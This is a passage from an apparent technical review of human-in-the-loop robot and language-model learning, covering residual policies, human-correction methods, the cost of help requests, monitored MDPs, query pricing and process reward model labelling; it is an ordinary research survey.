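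Switching the residual on only where the robot needs it can limit the harm. In *RL Token* (2026), a frozen vision-language-action model does the easy parts of a task, and reinforcement learning refines its actions in one critical phase, such as driving a screw or fastening a zip tie. An operator signals whether each attempt at that phase succeeded.

### PARTS

Su and colleagues extended this approach to tasks with several bottlenecks. Their method, PARTS (Policy Adaptation with RL on Targeted Subtasks), works as follows:

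1. People watch the base policy fail and name the bottleneck subgoals.
2. For each bottleneck, they give a few short demonstrations and write a *contract*. It states when the step begins, which movements the residual may change and by how much, what counts as success, and how long an attempt may last.
3. Coding agents turn the contract into three programs, which switch the residual on and off, judge success (asking a person when unsure), and reset the scene. People review the programs' decisions on labelled attempts, and the agents revise the code.
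4. The robot practises each bottleneck by reinforcement learning, with a separate residual policy for each.
5. During the full task, the base policy is in control except at the bottlenecks, where the residual adjusts its actions.

The learner therefore doesn't choose its own bottlenecks, unlike the system in *SEES*. Su and colleagues leave that to future work.

#### What the residual may change

At each step the robot carries out

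$$a = \text{clip}(a_{\text{base}} + B\,M\,u),$$

where $u$ is the residual policy's output, with each component between −1 and 1. The mask $M$ is 1 for movements that the residual may change and 0 for all others, $B$ sets the largest allowed change, and clipping keeps the command within the robot's limits.

The contract for picking up a toy brick with the right arm lets the residual change only how far the gripper opens, by at most half of its range. The base policy still controls where the arm goes. The residual switches on when the gripper is open at table height and a camera repeatedly shows a brick near the centre of its image. An attempt succeeds if the robot lifts the brick at least 5 centimetres and holds it for a second. The robot then lowers the brick, lets go and tries again, so it can practise without a person resetting the scene.

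#### Local rewards and retraining

The success program gives a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt at a bottleneck. Each attempt lasts 3 to 15 seconds, while the full tasks take 20 to 120 seconds. The base policy already succeeded at each bottleneck more than 25% of the time, so the robot often had a success to learn from. A reward for completing the whole earbuds task would have been much rarer.

Training moves the residual towards adjustments with high predicted reward and those the robot used in successful attempts. It can also push the residual back towards zero in situations from failed attempts.

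For bottlenecks with few successes, the system periodically retrains the residual from scratch on all the successful attempts and a random share of the failures. With 30 successes and 70 failures, keeping 30% of the failures raises the share of successes in the data from 30% to 59%. An operator picks one of the resulting versions, and practice continues from there.

Retraining on successes from many restarts also addresses a drawback of restarting just before the hard step. Between attempts at inserting the earbuds, the charging case stayed in nearly the same position in the robot's other hand, so the residual could learn an adjustment that worked only for that position. In the full task, the robot holds the case slightly differently each time. Without retraining, the robot succeeded less often both at individual steps and on the full earbud task.

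#### Results

Su and colleagues tested each method on 20 full attempts per task. The share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%, cable success rose from 50% to 95%, and whole-task success on the earbuds rose to four times the base policy's rate. Successful cable attempts took 20.1 seconds on average, down from 35.8.

In the paper's abstract, the two-armed robot's "complete-task success" rose from 32% to 61% across the LEGO and earbud tasks. These figures appear to be averages of two different measures, LEGO progress and earbud success. If earbud success rose from 10% to 40%, which fits the fourfold increase, averaging it with LEGO progress gives exactly 32% and 61%. In that case, the 61% is not a rate of completed tasks, and the robot still failed at the earbud task more often than it succeeded.

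The rise from 10 to 19 successes in 20 trials on the cable task is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for the earbuds is weaker. If the inferred counts of 2 and 8 are right, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

The other learning methods got the same amount of robot practice time, not counting resets and pauses for training. On the cable task, RLT, the method from *RL Token*, succeeded 14 times out of 20 and PARTS succeeded 19 times, a difference that could be due to chance. EXPO-FT, which keeps updating the base policy, succeeded only 4 times. It sometimes lost the ability to unplug the cable, which the base policy had done reliably. Freezing the base policy is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

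None of the robots received human corrections during practice, although EXPO-FT normally uses them and RLT can. The comparison therefore supports concentrating practice on bottlenecks when nobody corrects the robot, but it doesn't show that PARTS would beat the other methods in their usual form.

People still had to do considerable work. The base policies had already learned from 100 demonstrations of the cable task, 282 of the earbud task and 500 of LEGO sorting, though most of the earbud demonstrations and all the LEGO ones came from a public collection. People also wrote the contracts and reviewed the programs. During practice, the LEGO and cable tasks ran without human labels or resets. On the earbud task, a person checked the labels, because an earbud resting on the case looks much like one properly inserted. A person also had to remove inserted earbuds and pick up any that fell on the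 floor.

### What corrections add to practice

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, shows how much corrections during practice can help. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that detects success from camera images. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, and a person takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a situation it can't recover from.

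The system stores demonstrations and corrections together, and draws half of each training batch from that store. The other half comes from everything that happened during practice. So even if human actions make up only 5% of the recorded steps, they make up at least half of what the policy trains on. But the policy doesn't have to copy them, because reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to success, whoever chose them.

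The table compares success rates over 100 trials per task.

| Task | Practice alone | Practice after 200 demonstrations | HG-DAgger with a similar amount of correction | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 0% | 48% | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a dashboard panel | 0% | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | – | 100% |

On the first two tasks, corrections worked where even many demonstrations did not. They were unnecessary for flipping the object, a fast movement that is hard to interrupt usefully. The results for HG-DAgger, which clones the corrections, suggest that the learning method also matters. Across all the tasks, HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the cloned ones, because reinforcement learning can find a quicker movement than the teacher's.

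Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections worked best. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, because this makes the learner overestimate how promising its situation was before the takeover. ThriftyDAgger does use long interventions, but it clones the teacher's actions rather than estimating their value to improve on them.

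#### Correcting the residual directly

In Res-HIL, Iavorskaia and colleagues combined human corrections with a frozen base policy. When a person takes over, the residual policy is trained directly to copy the difference between the person's action and the base policy's. The three steps before the takeover receive a small penalty because they probably contributed to the problem.

The base policies learned from 20 demonstrations per task. After ten minutes of training, Res-HIL succeeded 66% and 92% of the time on two versions of a task that involved routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in. HIL-SERL, which has to learn the whole task, had no successes on either version even after 45 minutes. HIL-SERL eventually did nearly as well as Res-HIL on the peg tasks, so the frozen base policy helped most on the longer cable task.

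The corrections were most useful as examples to copy. On the easier peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% in 30 minutes, and without copying, it reached only 20%.

Res-HIL succeeded more often on the cable task than training on 100 demonstrations did, but it didn't clearly save human time. Collecting the 100 demonstrations took about an hour. Res-HIL started from 20, which would take about 12 minutes to collect, but someone then had to supervise up to 45 minutes of training. Success rose from 92% to 100% with three cameras and from 80% to 88% with two.

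### Inconsistent and clumsy teachers

Real corrections are often poor. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they corrected a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers judged the corrections with a reference policy that could already do each task. By its estimate, a person's corrective action left the robot on average 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

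These estimates may be too harsh, because the reference policy has its own way of doing the task. A person who approaches an object from the other side may score badly even though their method works. But such differences still cause trouble for a learner, because copying a mixture of two good approaches can produce a bad one. *ROVE* (2026) also assumes that corrections to humanoid robots vary in quality, since such robots are complicated to control.

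Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. It prevents the bonus from raising the estimated value of earlier steps, because otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble to receive help. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer.

On a task of putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL trained a residual that succeeded in 15 of 30 trials. The same method without the bonus never succeeded, and it had 36 takeovers during training, compared with 17 for Q-OIL. In simulation, cloning the corrections worked about as well as the best methods when the teacher was perfect, but did worse with less skilled teachers.

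#### Weighting corrections by situation

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that people's actions were consistent while picking up a decorative knot but varied while hanging it on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, estimates how much human actions vary in each situation. It keeps the policy close to those actions when they vary little and relies more on reinforcement learning when they vary a lot.

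SiLRI reached 100% success on the knot task after an hour. HG-DAgger improved quickly at first but fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated in its data. The researchers also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block. SiLRI's success stayed around 74%, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more between the two operators. With only two operators, this is limited evidence about teachers in general.

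#### BEE

A teacher correcting the grip on the cup might always raise the gripper to the same height but turn the wrist differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency separately for each dimension of the action, such as each joint of the arm.

BEE freezes a vision-language-action model and trains a residual policy on top of it. A separate *correction model* learns from past takeovers to predict how a person would change the frozen policy's proposed action, and how much such changes vary. Let $h_j$ be the predicted corrected action along dimension $j$, and $\sigma_j$ the predicted spread of the corrections. Training then looks for the action $a$ with the highest estimated value, subject to

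$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j-h_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ a fixed limit. Another term discourages large departures from the frozen policy's proposal. If the spread is three times larger for wrist rotation than for height, a deviation in height counts nine times as much as an equal deviation in rotation. The robot then stays close to the teacher's height and finds a good rotation through practice. The spread of real corrections did vary about threefold across the seven joints of one robot arm.

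Zhao, Yan and colleagues tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated task. BEE and RLT each used about 20 episodes of human corrections followed by 70 practice episodes on the real tasks, or 25 in simulation. The success rates come from three rounds of 20 trials.

| Task | Base policy | RLT | BEE | Training steps under human control, RLT | Training steps under human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
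| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

BEE averaged 91%, compared with 58% for RLT. But the charger and cloth figures cover only the critical phase of each task, so the averages don't measure whole-task success. On the cloth task, a person controlled the robot for about two thirds of the training steps, which is much more than occasional help.

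Corrections can make a good policy worse. On the charger task, DAgger, which copied the operator's corrections, fell from the base policy's 90% to 63%. RLT also fell below the base policy at first, but it reached 97% with about three times as much practice data.

A version of BEE with a single weight for all dimensions in each situation, instead of separate weights, did as well as BEE on the charger task but much worse on the snack packet. SiLRI and HIL-SERL had no successes on the snack packet, but both had to learn their policies from scratch, so their results are weak evidence of how well they use corrections.

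The correction model is less reliable where it has seen few corrections, and Zhao, Yan and colleagues leave the use of several operators to future work. A teacher can also be consistent but wrong. If a teacher always gripped the cup by the rim, the predicted spread would be small, and BEE would keep the robot close to a bad grip.

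## How much human time and attention does asking take?

A request for help takes up more of a person's time than just answering it, because they may also have to stop other work, find out what the robot is doing, and tidy up afterwards. In two user studies, well-timed requests lowered people's workload and let the robots get more done. Neither study measured how long people took to get back into their own work after an interruption, but which method takes the least of a person's time can depend on this.

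### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | For the cup errand | Largest when |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Following every errand in case the grip slips | The person decides when to step in |
| Being interrupted | Leaving other work and returning to it | The robot asks often |
| Understanding the situation | Seeing how the fingers sit on the handle | The robot is in an unusual position |
| Acting | Steering the gripper | The person stays in control for long stretches |
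| Resetting the scene | Picking the cup up off the floor | The robot can't undo its failures |

Reducing one demand on a person's time or attention often increases another. A robot that asks for help saves the person from watching it but interrupts them. Asking early can also avoid a reset. Suppose a robot drops 39 cups in 100 errands, and a person needs 30 seconds to reset the scene each time. The resets take about 20 minutes. If the robot instead asks for help before each of those 39 grips, and before six others that would have succeeded, and each request takes 20 seconds, the person spends 15 minutes and no cup falls. Asking before all 100 grips would take about 33 minutes.

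### The burden formula

The LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger papers combine three of these costs (being interrupted, understanding the situation and acting) in one measure. In the version that Hoque and colleagues used for ThriftyDAgger, the burden of an attempt is

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions and $I$ the average number of teacher actions in each. The switching delay $L$ is the time lost in taking control and handing it back, measured in units of one teacher action. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $10L + 20$, while two interventions of ten actions each cost $2L + 20$. If $L$ is 30, the first arrangement costs 320 units and the second costs 80.

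With the average counts from the peg test, the burden of a successful training episode is $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger and $1.46L + 13.2$ for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if a switch takes longer than about 52 actions, which is roughly a minute and three quarters at the two seconds or so per action that people needed in the user study described below. A switch will probably take less time than that if the person only has to change windows on a computer, but it may take more if they have to walk across a building.

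These averages leave out failed episodes. Over the whole of training, ThriftyDAgger needed 84 interventions and about 4,150 teacher actions, compared with 82 interventions and about 1,000 actions for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's total burden is therefore higher whatever the switching delay. But it completed 76 episodes during training, compared with 37 for LazyDAgger, so the burden per completed episode is equal at a delay of about 25 actions. ThriftyDAgger also produced a better policy, which the burden formula doesn't include.

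The formula also leaves out watching, which matters for human-gated methods. With HG-DAgger, a successful episode on the peg task had 20.3 teacher actions and 97.1 robot actions, and the teacher had to follow all of them. If watching a step takes as much effort as acting, and a teacher who is already watching can take over without delay, HG-DAgger requires the effort of 117.4 actions per episode. ThriftyDAgger would then require less effort unless a switch took more than about 84 actions' worth.

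Longer interventions start to save human time at a shorter switching delay in some tasks than in others. In the LazyDAgger study, Hoque and colleagues calculated the delay above which LazyDAgger takes less human time than SafeDAgger, which makes shorter and more frequent requests. Counting the switch from robot to human control and back, this delay was zero, about 9 and about 15 actions on three simulated movement tasks. It was about half an action when a real robot had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. The robot completed the cloth task in eight of ten trials with LazyDAgger and two of ten with SafeDAgger, whose interventions often ended too soon.

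Both papers assume values for the switching delay rather than measuring it in people doing real work. They show which method takes less human time at each value.

### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people aged 18 to 37. Each person supervised three simulated robots on the peg task and played a card-matching memory game when no robot needed help. A chime announced each request, and participants answered requests in the order they arrived. Every participant used all four methods, in random order. They didn't play the game with HG-DAgger, because they had to watch the robots throughout.

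| Method | Interventions | Teacher actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Steps each robot waited, out of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 |

ThriftyDAgger had the best result on every measure. It needed the fewest teacher actions and the fewest interventions, so in this setting it took less of the teacher's time than the other methods, however long each switch took. The robots moved twice as far per action as in the earlier peg test, and their movements included some random noise, which may explain why the two results differ.

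Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger, and they felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations with SafeDAgger.

People did better at the card game with ThriftyDAgger mostly because they had more free time. They had about 260 seconds when they weren't controlling a robot, compared with 194 with LazyDAgger and 165 with SafeDAgger. They found about 7.6 pairs per free minute with ThriftyDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 6.4 with SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, yet people played at almost the same speed with both. Interruptions therefore seem to have taken up little time beyond what people spent helping. The researchers chose the game to represent work that needs continual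 focus, such as writing a paper, but a card game may be easier to resume than that kind of work.

The count of completed tasks includes tasks that people helped with, so the study measures how well people and robots worked together, not how much the robots learned.

### A walking robot on a mission

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied requests during a mission instead of during training. The robot's navigation system didn't learn from the answers. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They could help by marking a place for it to walk to. At the same time, they had to check whether the robot had labelled objects in its camera images correctly.

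Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned rule controlled the alerts. Jiang and colleagues had trained it on 134 simulated missions, partly by having it predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. It mostly sent alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone, and in those situations it sent them more often if help was likely to be useful.

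| Measure (average) | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned rule, the robot explored significantly more and participants reported significantly less workload than in either of the other sessions. Trust did not differ significantly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may have found the fixed rule easy to trust because it reacted to things they could see, such as the robot stopping.

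Average workload was higher without alerts than with either kind. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects, because they didn't have to keep watching the robot. An interruption can therefore reduce the total burden if it spares people enough watching.

After an alert, the robot took an average of 11.0 seconds to resume useful exploration with the learned rule and 14.0 seconds with the fixed rule. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. These times include the person's response to the alert, but not any further time the person needed to return fully to checking objects.

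### One person, several learners

When one person serves several robots, a robot may have to wait even if the person answers every request promptly. Let $\rho$ be the share of the person's time spent helping. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and the time needed for each varies widely, the average wait is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\text{average time to help}.$$

If helping takes 2 minutes, the average wait is 2 minutes when the person is busy 50% of the time, 8 minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. Waits are shorter in a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't make new requests. Still, a fully booked person will leave many robots idle.

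A first-come, first-served queue also ignores urgency, so a robot with a slipping cup may wait behind one that could safely pause. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each robot a priority score. Whenever a person is free, they help the highest-scoring robot that nobody else is helping. They stay with it for a minimum number of steps so that they don't keep switching between robots. All the robots share one policy, which learns from every correction.

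Their best method gives priority to robots that can't continue without a reset, then to those with uncertain policies, then to those likely to need a reset soon. At the start of training, though, it leaves the robots that need resets idle, because with a poor policy they would soon need another. People spend that time teaching a smaller number of robots.

The researchers measured performance by *return on human effort*:

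$$\frac{M}{N}\times\frac{\text{total reward}}{1+\text{total human time}},$$

where $M$ is the number of people and $N$ the number of robots. Human time includes both steering and resets. This ratio can reward a fleet for doing very little. A fleet that completes 10 tasks with 1 unit of human time scores twice as high as one of the same size that completes 100 tasks with 39 units. Hoque and colleagues therefore also counted completed tasks, resets and idle time.

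In simulation, 100 robots shared ten teachers on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in one hand. The method completed the most tasks in every case, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. On the cube task it needed more resets, perhaps because a robot that still couldn't do the task could drop the cube again after each reset.

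In simulation, trained policies acted as the teachers. Two people also supervised four real robot arms that pushed a block to a target. The new method again did best, but only slightly. One reason may be that people sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The policy then became uncertain about which push to make, although either would have worked, so the robot asked for help it didn't need.

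Hoque and colleagues assumed that people can move between robots without delay, which sets $L$ to zero in the burden formula. The minimum intervention in their simulations was five steps. If a switch took 20 steps, a five-step correction would take 25 steps of a person's time, and a rule that sends people to a new robot so readily could waste most of their time. They also assumed that all the teachers were equally skilled and that the network caused no delays.

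### Late and missing answers

A takeover is useless if it comes after the robot has dropped the cup. Feedback given while the robot keeps moving isn't tied to a particular action, so the learner may apply a late success label to the wrong one. If a robot acts ten times a second and the teacher says "no" two seconds after the grip slips, the label arrives 20 steps late. Storing a recording with each question avoids this problem, because the answer applies to that recording whenever it arrives.

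Many mathematical models don't account for the time people take to answer. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) assume that the learner receives each answer immediately. They acknowledge that keeping a person on call to answer this quickly is costly in itself, and impossible if the learner acts much faster than people can respond. They also mention TAMER, an earlier method for learning from a human trainer, which explicitly allows for delays and errors in people's responses.

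Sometimes the person doesn't answer. A *monitored Markov decision process* is a model of reinforcement learning in which a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the learner sees its reward. The monitor might be a person who sometimes leaves the room. A grip earns the same reward while the person is away, but the learner doesn't see it. A learner that treats a missing answer as a "no" would wrongly conclude that its grips fail whenever the person is away. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the reward is always visible and monitoring carries no penalty.

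*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) tested how learning changes when answers are rare. In a small grid world, the learner had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding a snake and some harmful squares whose rewards it could never see. It could press a button to turn on monitoring, which lost it 0.2 points per step. When monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time instead of always, the learner still found the safe route to the treasure, but much more slowly. The paper's theoretical limit on the number of poor decisions is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing an answer, so it is about twenty times higher at 5% than at 100%.

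Telling the learner when answers are likely makes up for some of this. A learner given a model of the monitor in advance needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the best route. A household robot told that its teacher was unavailable in the evenings could likewise save its most useful attempts for the daytime.

If an action's reward remains hidden after enough attempts, the method assumes the reward is as low as possible and avoids the action. A robot that never learned whether it may hold a cup by the rim would stop holding it that way. The robot may lose a good grip as a result, but it won't rely on one that nobody has approved. To keep the robot from giving up too early, the method sets aside some episodes for seeking missing rewards, and these become rarer over time. The method did better than an earlier one on 43 of 48 small test problems and about as well on the other five. It needs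 to count how often it has tried each action in each situation, so it doesn't yet apply to robots that work from camera images.

### Alert fatigue and unequal helpers

*Alert fatigue* means that people respond less carefully, or not at all, after too many unhelpful alerts. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the fixed rule sent an alert about every 35 seconds, and the learned rule sent one about every 56 seconds. Roughly nine alerts per session led to no useful help under the fixed rule, compared with about four under the learned rule. These counts include alerts the person ignored and answers that didn't get the robot moving. The sessions lasted ten minutes, so the study can't show whether people would start ignoring the robot over a full working day.

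The risk may increase as a learner improves, because false alarms make up a larger share of its requests, as in the Reward-DAgger example. If people start to ignore half the alerts, they will help with only 48% of failures, even if the detector catches 96%. But Jiang and colleagues warn that a person who seldom hears from the robot may lose track of what it is doing, and so take longer to understand each request.

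Jiang and colleagues also studied differences in skill, using simulated helpers based on recordings of 27 people. Under the fixed rule, the robot explored 8.3 square metres per alert with expert help and 4.7 with novice help. Under the learned rule, the figures were 21.1 and 16.7, which narrowed the relative gap between experts and novices from 43% to 21%. The simulated helpers always responded at once, but real novices may also be slower.

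The value of a request depends on who will answer it. Judging an attempt is easier than steering the robot, so a fleet could request success labels from anyone who is free and takeovers only from skilled operators. However, the fleet experiments assumed that all teachers were the same.

### A fixed budget or a price per question?

A person can subtract a penalty from the learner's reward for each request, instead of setting a query budget. The learner then decides whether the help is worth the penalty. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning includes no such penalty, even though providing rewards can take a lot of human labour.

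A budget is easier for a person to plan around. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering ThriftyDAgger's budget at night, when fewer people are available, and raising it during training. But a fixed rate of requests doesn't account for how much the learner can still gain. A robot may use up its requests while it is learning quickly, then keep asking after it has mastered the task.

If each question carries a penalty, the learner can weigh that penalty against the benefit of the answer. Krueger and colleagues studied a learner that repeatedly chooses between several options and loses a fixed amount of reward whenever it asks to see the reward it received. Its best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. A round without a question teaches the learner nothing and leaves fewer rounds in which to use an answer, so if asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later. This argument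 assumes that the options and the penalty stay the same, so a robot that moves to a new kitchen may have good reason to start asking again.

The learner also has to look several questions ahead, because one answer rarely changes which option it rates best. A learner that considers only the next question will stop asking too early. Krueger and colleagues proposed estimating how many answers it would take to change the top-rated option, then comparing the total penalty for asking with the expected loss from committing to that option now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given penalty per question, but it was more reliable across different penalties. They also note that there is no point in asking about the reward for something the learner can't avoid, such as the starting position in chess, because the answer won't change what it does.

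#### How a high price teaches silence

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a learner in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. The learner can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which loses it points. Many learning methods explore by assuming that anything untested is excellent until experience shows otherwise. A learner using such a method assumes that both coins are equally good, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. Because it never sees the reward, it never corrects the assumption and keeps taking the small coin.

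The best policy in the long run is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the learner has to take the penalty for pressing the button a few times to find this out. Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploring from collecting reward. Their learner tries whichever action it has tried least at increasingly long intervals, even if that action looks unrewarding.

The cup example shows both the same effect and its opposite. Suppose the robot has 100 errands left and earns one point for each secure grip. It succeeds 60% of the time on its own. A person who takes over always succeeds, and after five takeovers the robot has learned enough to succeed 90% of the time. The table gives the robot's expected total after deducting points for help.

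| Price of a takeover | Never ask | Ask five times, then stop | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 90.25 | 95 |
| 1 | 60 | 85.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 40.5 | −900 |

If the penalty for a takeover is less than 0.1 points, the robot does best by asking every time. Between 0.1 and 6.1 points, it does best by asking five times and then working alone. Above 6.1 points, it does best by never asking, so it keeps dropping 40% of the cups.

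A short-sighted robot stops asking at a much lower penalty. A takeover raises its chance of success on the current errand by only 0.4, so it won't accept a penalty of more than 0.4 points, even though five lessons would be worth far more over 100 errands. Even a far-sighted robot would accept at most 0.7 points per takeover if only ten errands remained.

A budget of five takeovers would produce the best learning in this example, but only if the robot used them at the start. If it had to spread them out to one every 20 errands, the fifth would come on the last errand and the expected total would be only 62.

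#### How free help teaches dependence

If there is no penalty for asking, the robot earns 100 points by always asking and 90.5 by learning to work alone. It may get better at gripping as it trains on the takeovers, but it gains no points by using that skill, so the person has to attend all 100 errands. Q-OIL addresses a related problem with a safeguard against robots that get into trouble to receive help.

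One remedy is to give the robot points only for grips it completes alone. With no penalty for asking, always asking earns nothing, never asking earns 60 points, and asking five times earns 85.5, so the robot does best by learning from the person and then working alone. But this rule removes its reason to call for help when a cup is about to fall, because a rescued cup earns no more than a broken one. The reward would need a separate penalty for breakages that a call could have prevented.

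The evidence for the two effects is uneven. When Krueger and colleagues set a large penalty for asking in one of their test problems, a learner that never asked did remarkably well compared with those that did, which fits the first effect. The second follows from the arithmetic, but none of these experiments gave a learner help without penalty for a long time and then measured how well it worked alone. Learners such as ThriftyDAgger are less prone to either effect because they use thresholds to decide when to ask, rather than choosing requests to maximise a reward.

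## Does the approach work for language-model agents?

Choosing questions carefully helps language models learn from fewer answers, but in most of the experiments the answers came from another model rather than a person. People have labelled hundreds of thousands of steps of mathematical reasoning, but the main estimate of how much labelling careful selection saved doesn't come from their labels. Agents that can ask for missing information during a long task often ask late or not at all.

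### What changes when the learner writes

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, each line of the solution can serve as a subgoal. When it operates a computer, the natural unit is a *turn*, which is one action, such as a click or a command, with any reasoning the model writes before it. Attempts are easy to repeat because a program can restore the text up to any line and generate a thousand continuations, whereas someone has to pick up the cup a robot drops. But judging a step is often harder. Anyone can see that a cup has fallen, but finding the wrong line in a university-level proof takes someone who knows the subject.

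Small errors still compound for language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared coding agents with the stronger models that taught them, and found that the situations the agents and their teachers encountered diverged as the task went on. A language model also reads its own earlier reasoning and commands before each new action, so an early mistake can keep influencing later actions.

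### People who label reasoning steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a model to judge mathematical solutions. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions line by line, and people marked each line as positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative line, much as the teacher in hierarchical guidance stops at the first failed subgoal. The judging model, called a *process reward model*, learned from these labels to predict the probability that each line was correct. It scored a whole solution by multiplying those probabilities, as with the steps of the cup errand. When it picked the best of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. The model that wrote the solutions did not train on the labels.

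Checking solutions with obvious mistakes wastes people's time, so Lightman and colleagues sent people "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current reward model scored highly although the final answer was wrong. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one line of each. Singh and colleagues' robot also asked about its highest-scoring attempts, but in Lightman and colleagues' work a program had already compared the final answer with the correct one, so the person only had to find where the solution went wrong. This selection can catch the reward model's confident mistakes, which a search for uncertain cases would miss, but it requires problems with known answers.

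The researchers collected about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions, mostly in ten rounds with retraining between rounds. They admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

The researchers estimated that this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. Collecting human labels both ways would have been too expensive, so they used the large reward model to label data for smaller ones. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions it chose, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The researchers then fitted lines to the results for different amounts of data and compared the slopes.

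The largest selected set did slightly worse than its trend line predicted, perhaps because it used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions and so lacked variety. Retraining the selector during collection was unstable and didn't improve results, although the researchers had retrained their model between rounds when people did the labelling. The 2.6 figure is therefore reasonable evidence that selection helps, but it doesn't measure how much human work was saved.

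### What has replaced their labels

Later work mostly replaced people with computation. One method, *Monte Carlo estimation*, has a model finish the solution many times from a given line and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* that this takes a lot of computation and often fails to find the first error, because the result depends heavily on the model that finishes the solution. A strong model may reach the right answer despite a wrong line, and a weak one may fail after a correct line. Other developers had a language model judge the lines directly, or used such a judge to filter out unreliable Monte Carlo labels.

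Duan and colleagues reduced the amount of automatic labelling by having a larger reasoning model label only uncertain solutions. Their reward model has several output layers, each of which predicts the probability that a line is correct. With the thresholds they chose, a solution counts as uncertain if, at any line up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is between 5% and 95% or the predictions disagree too much.

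On 100,000 solutions, this method matched the accuracy of labelling everything while using half as many labels. It scored 3.3 percentage points higher than random selection with the same number of labels. The researchers chose the uncertainty thresholds on the same benchmark they used to report these results, which favours their method, although most other thresholds also beat random selection.

#### Where experts still label

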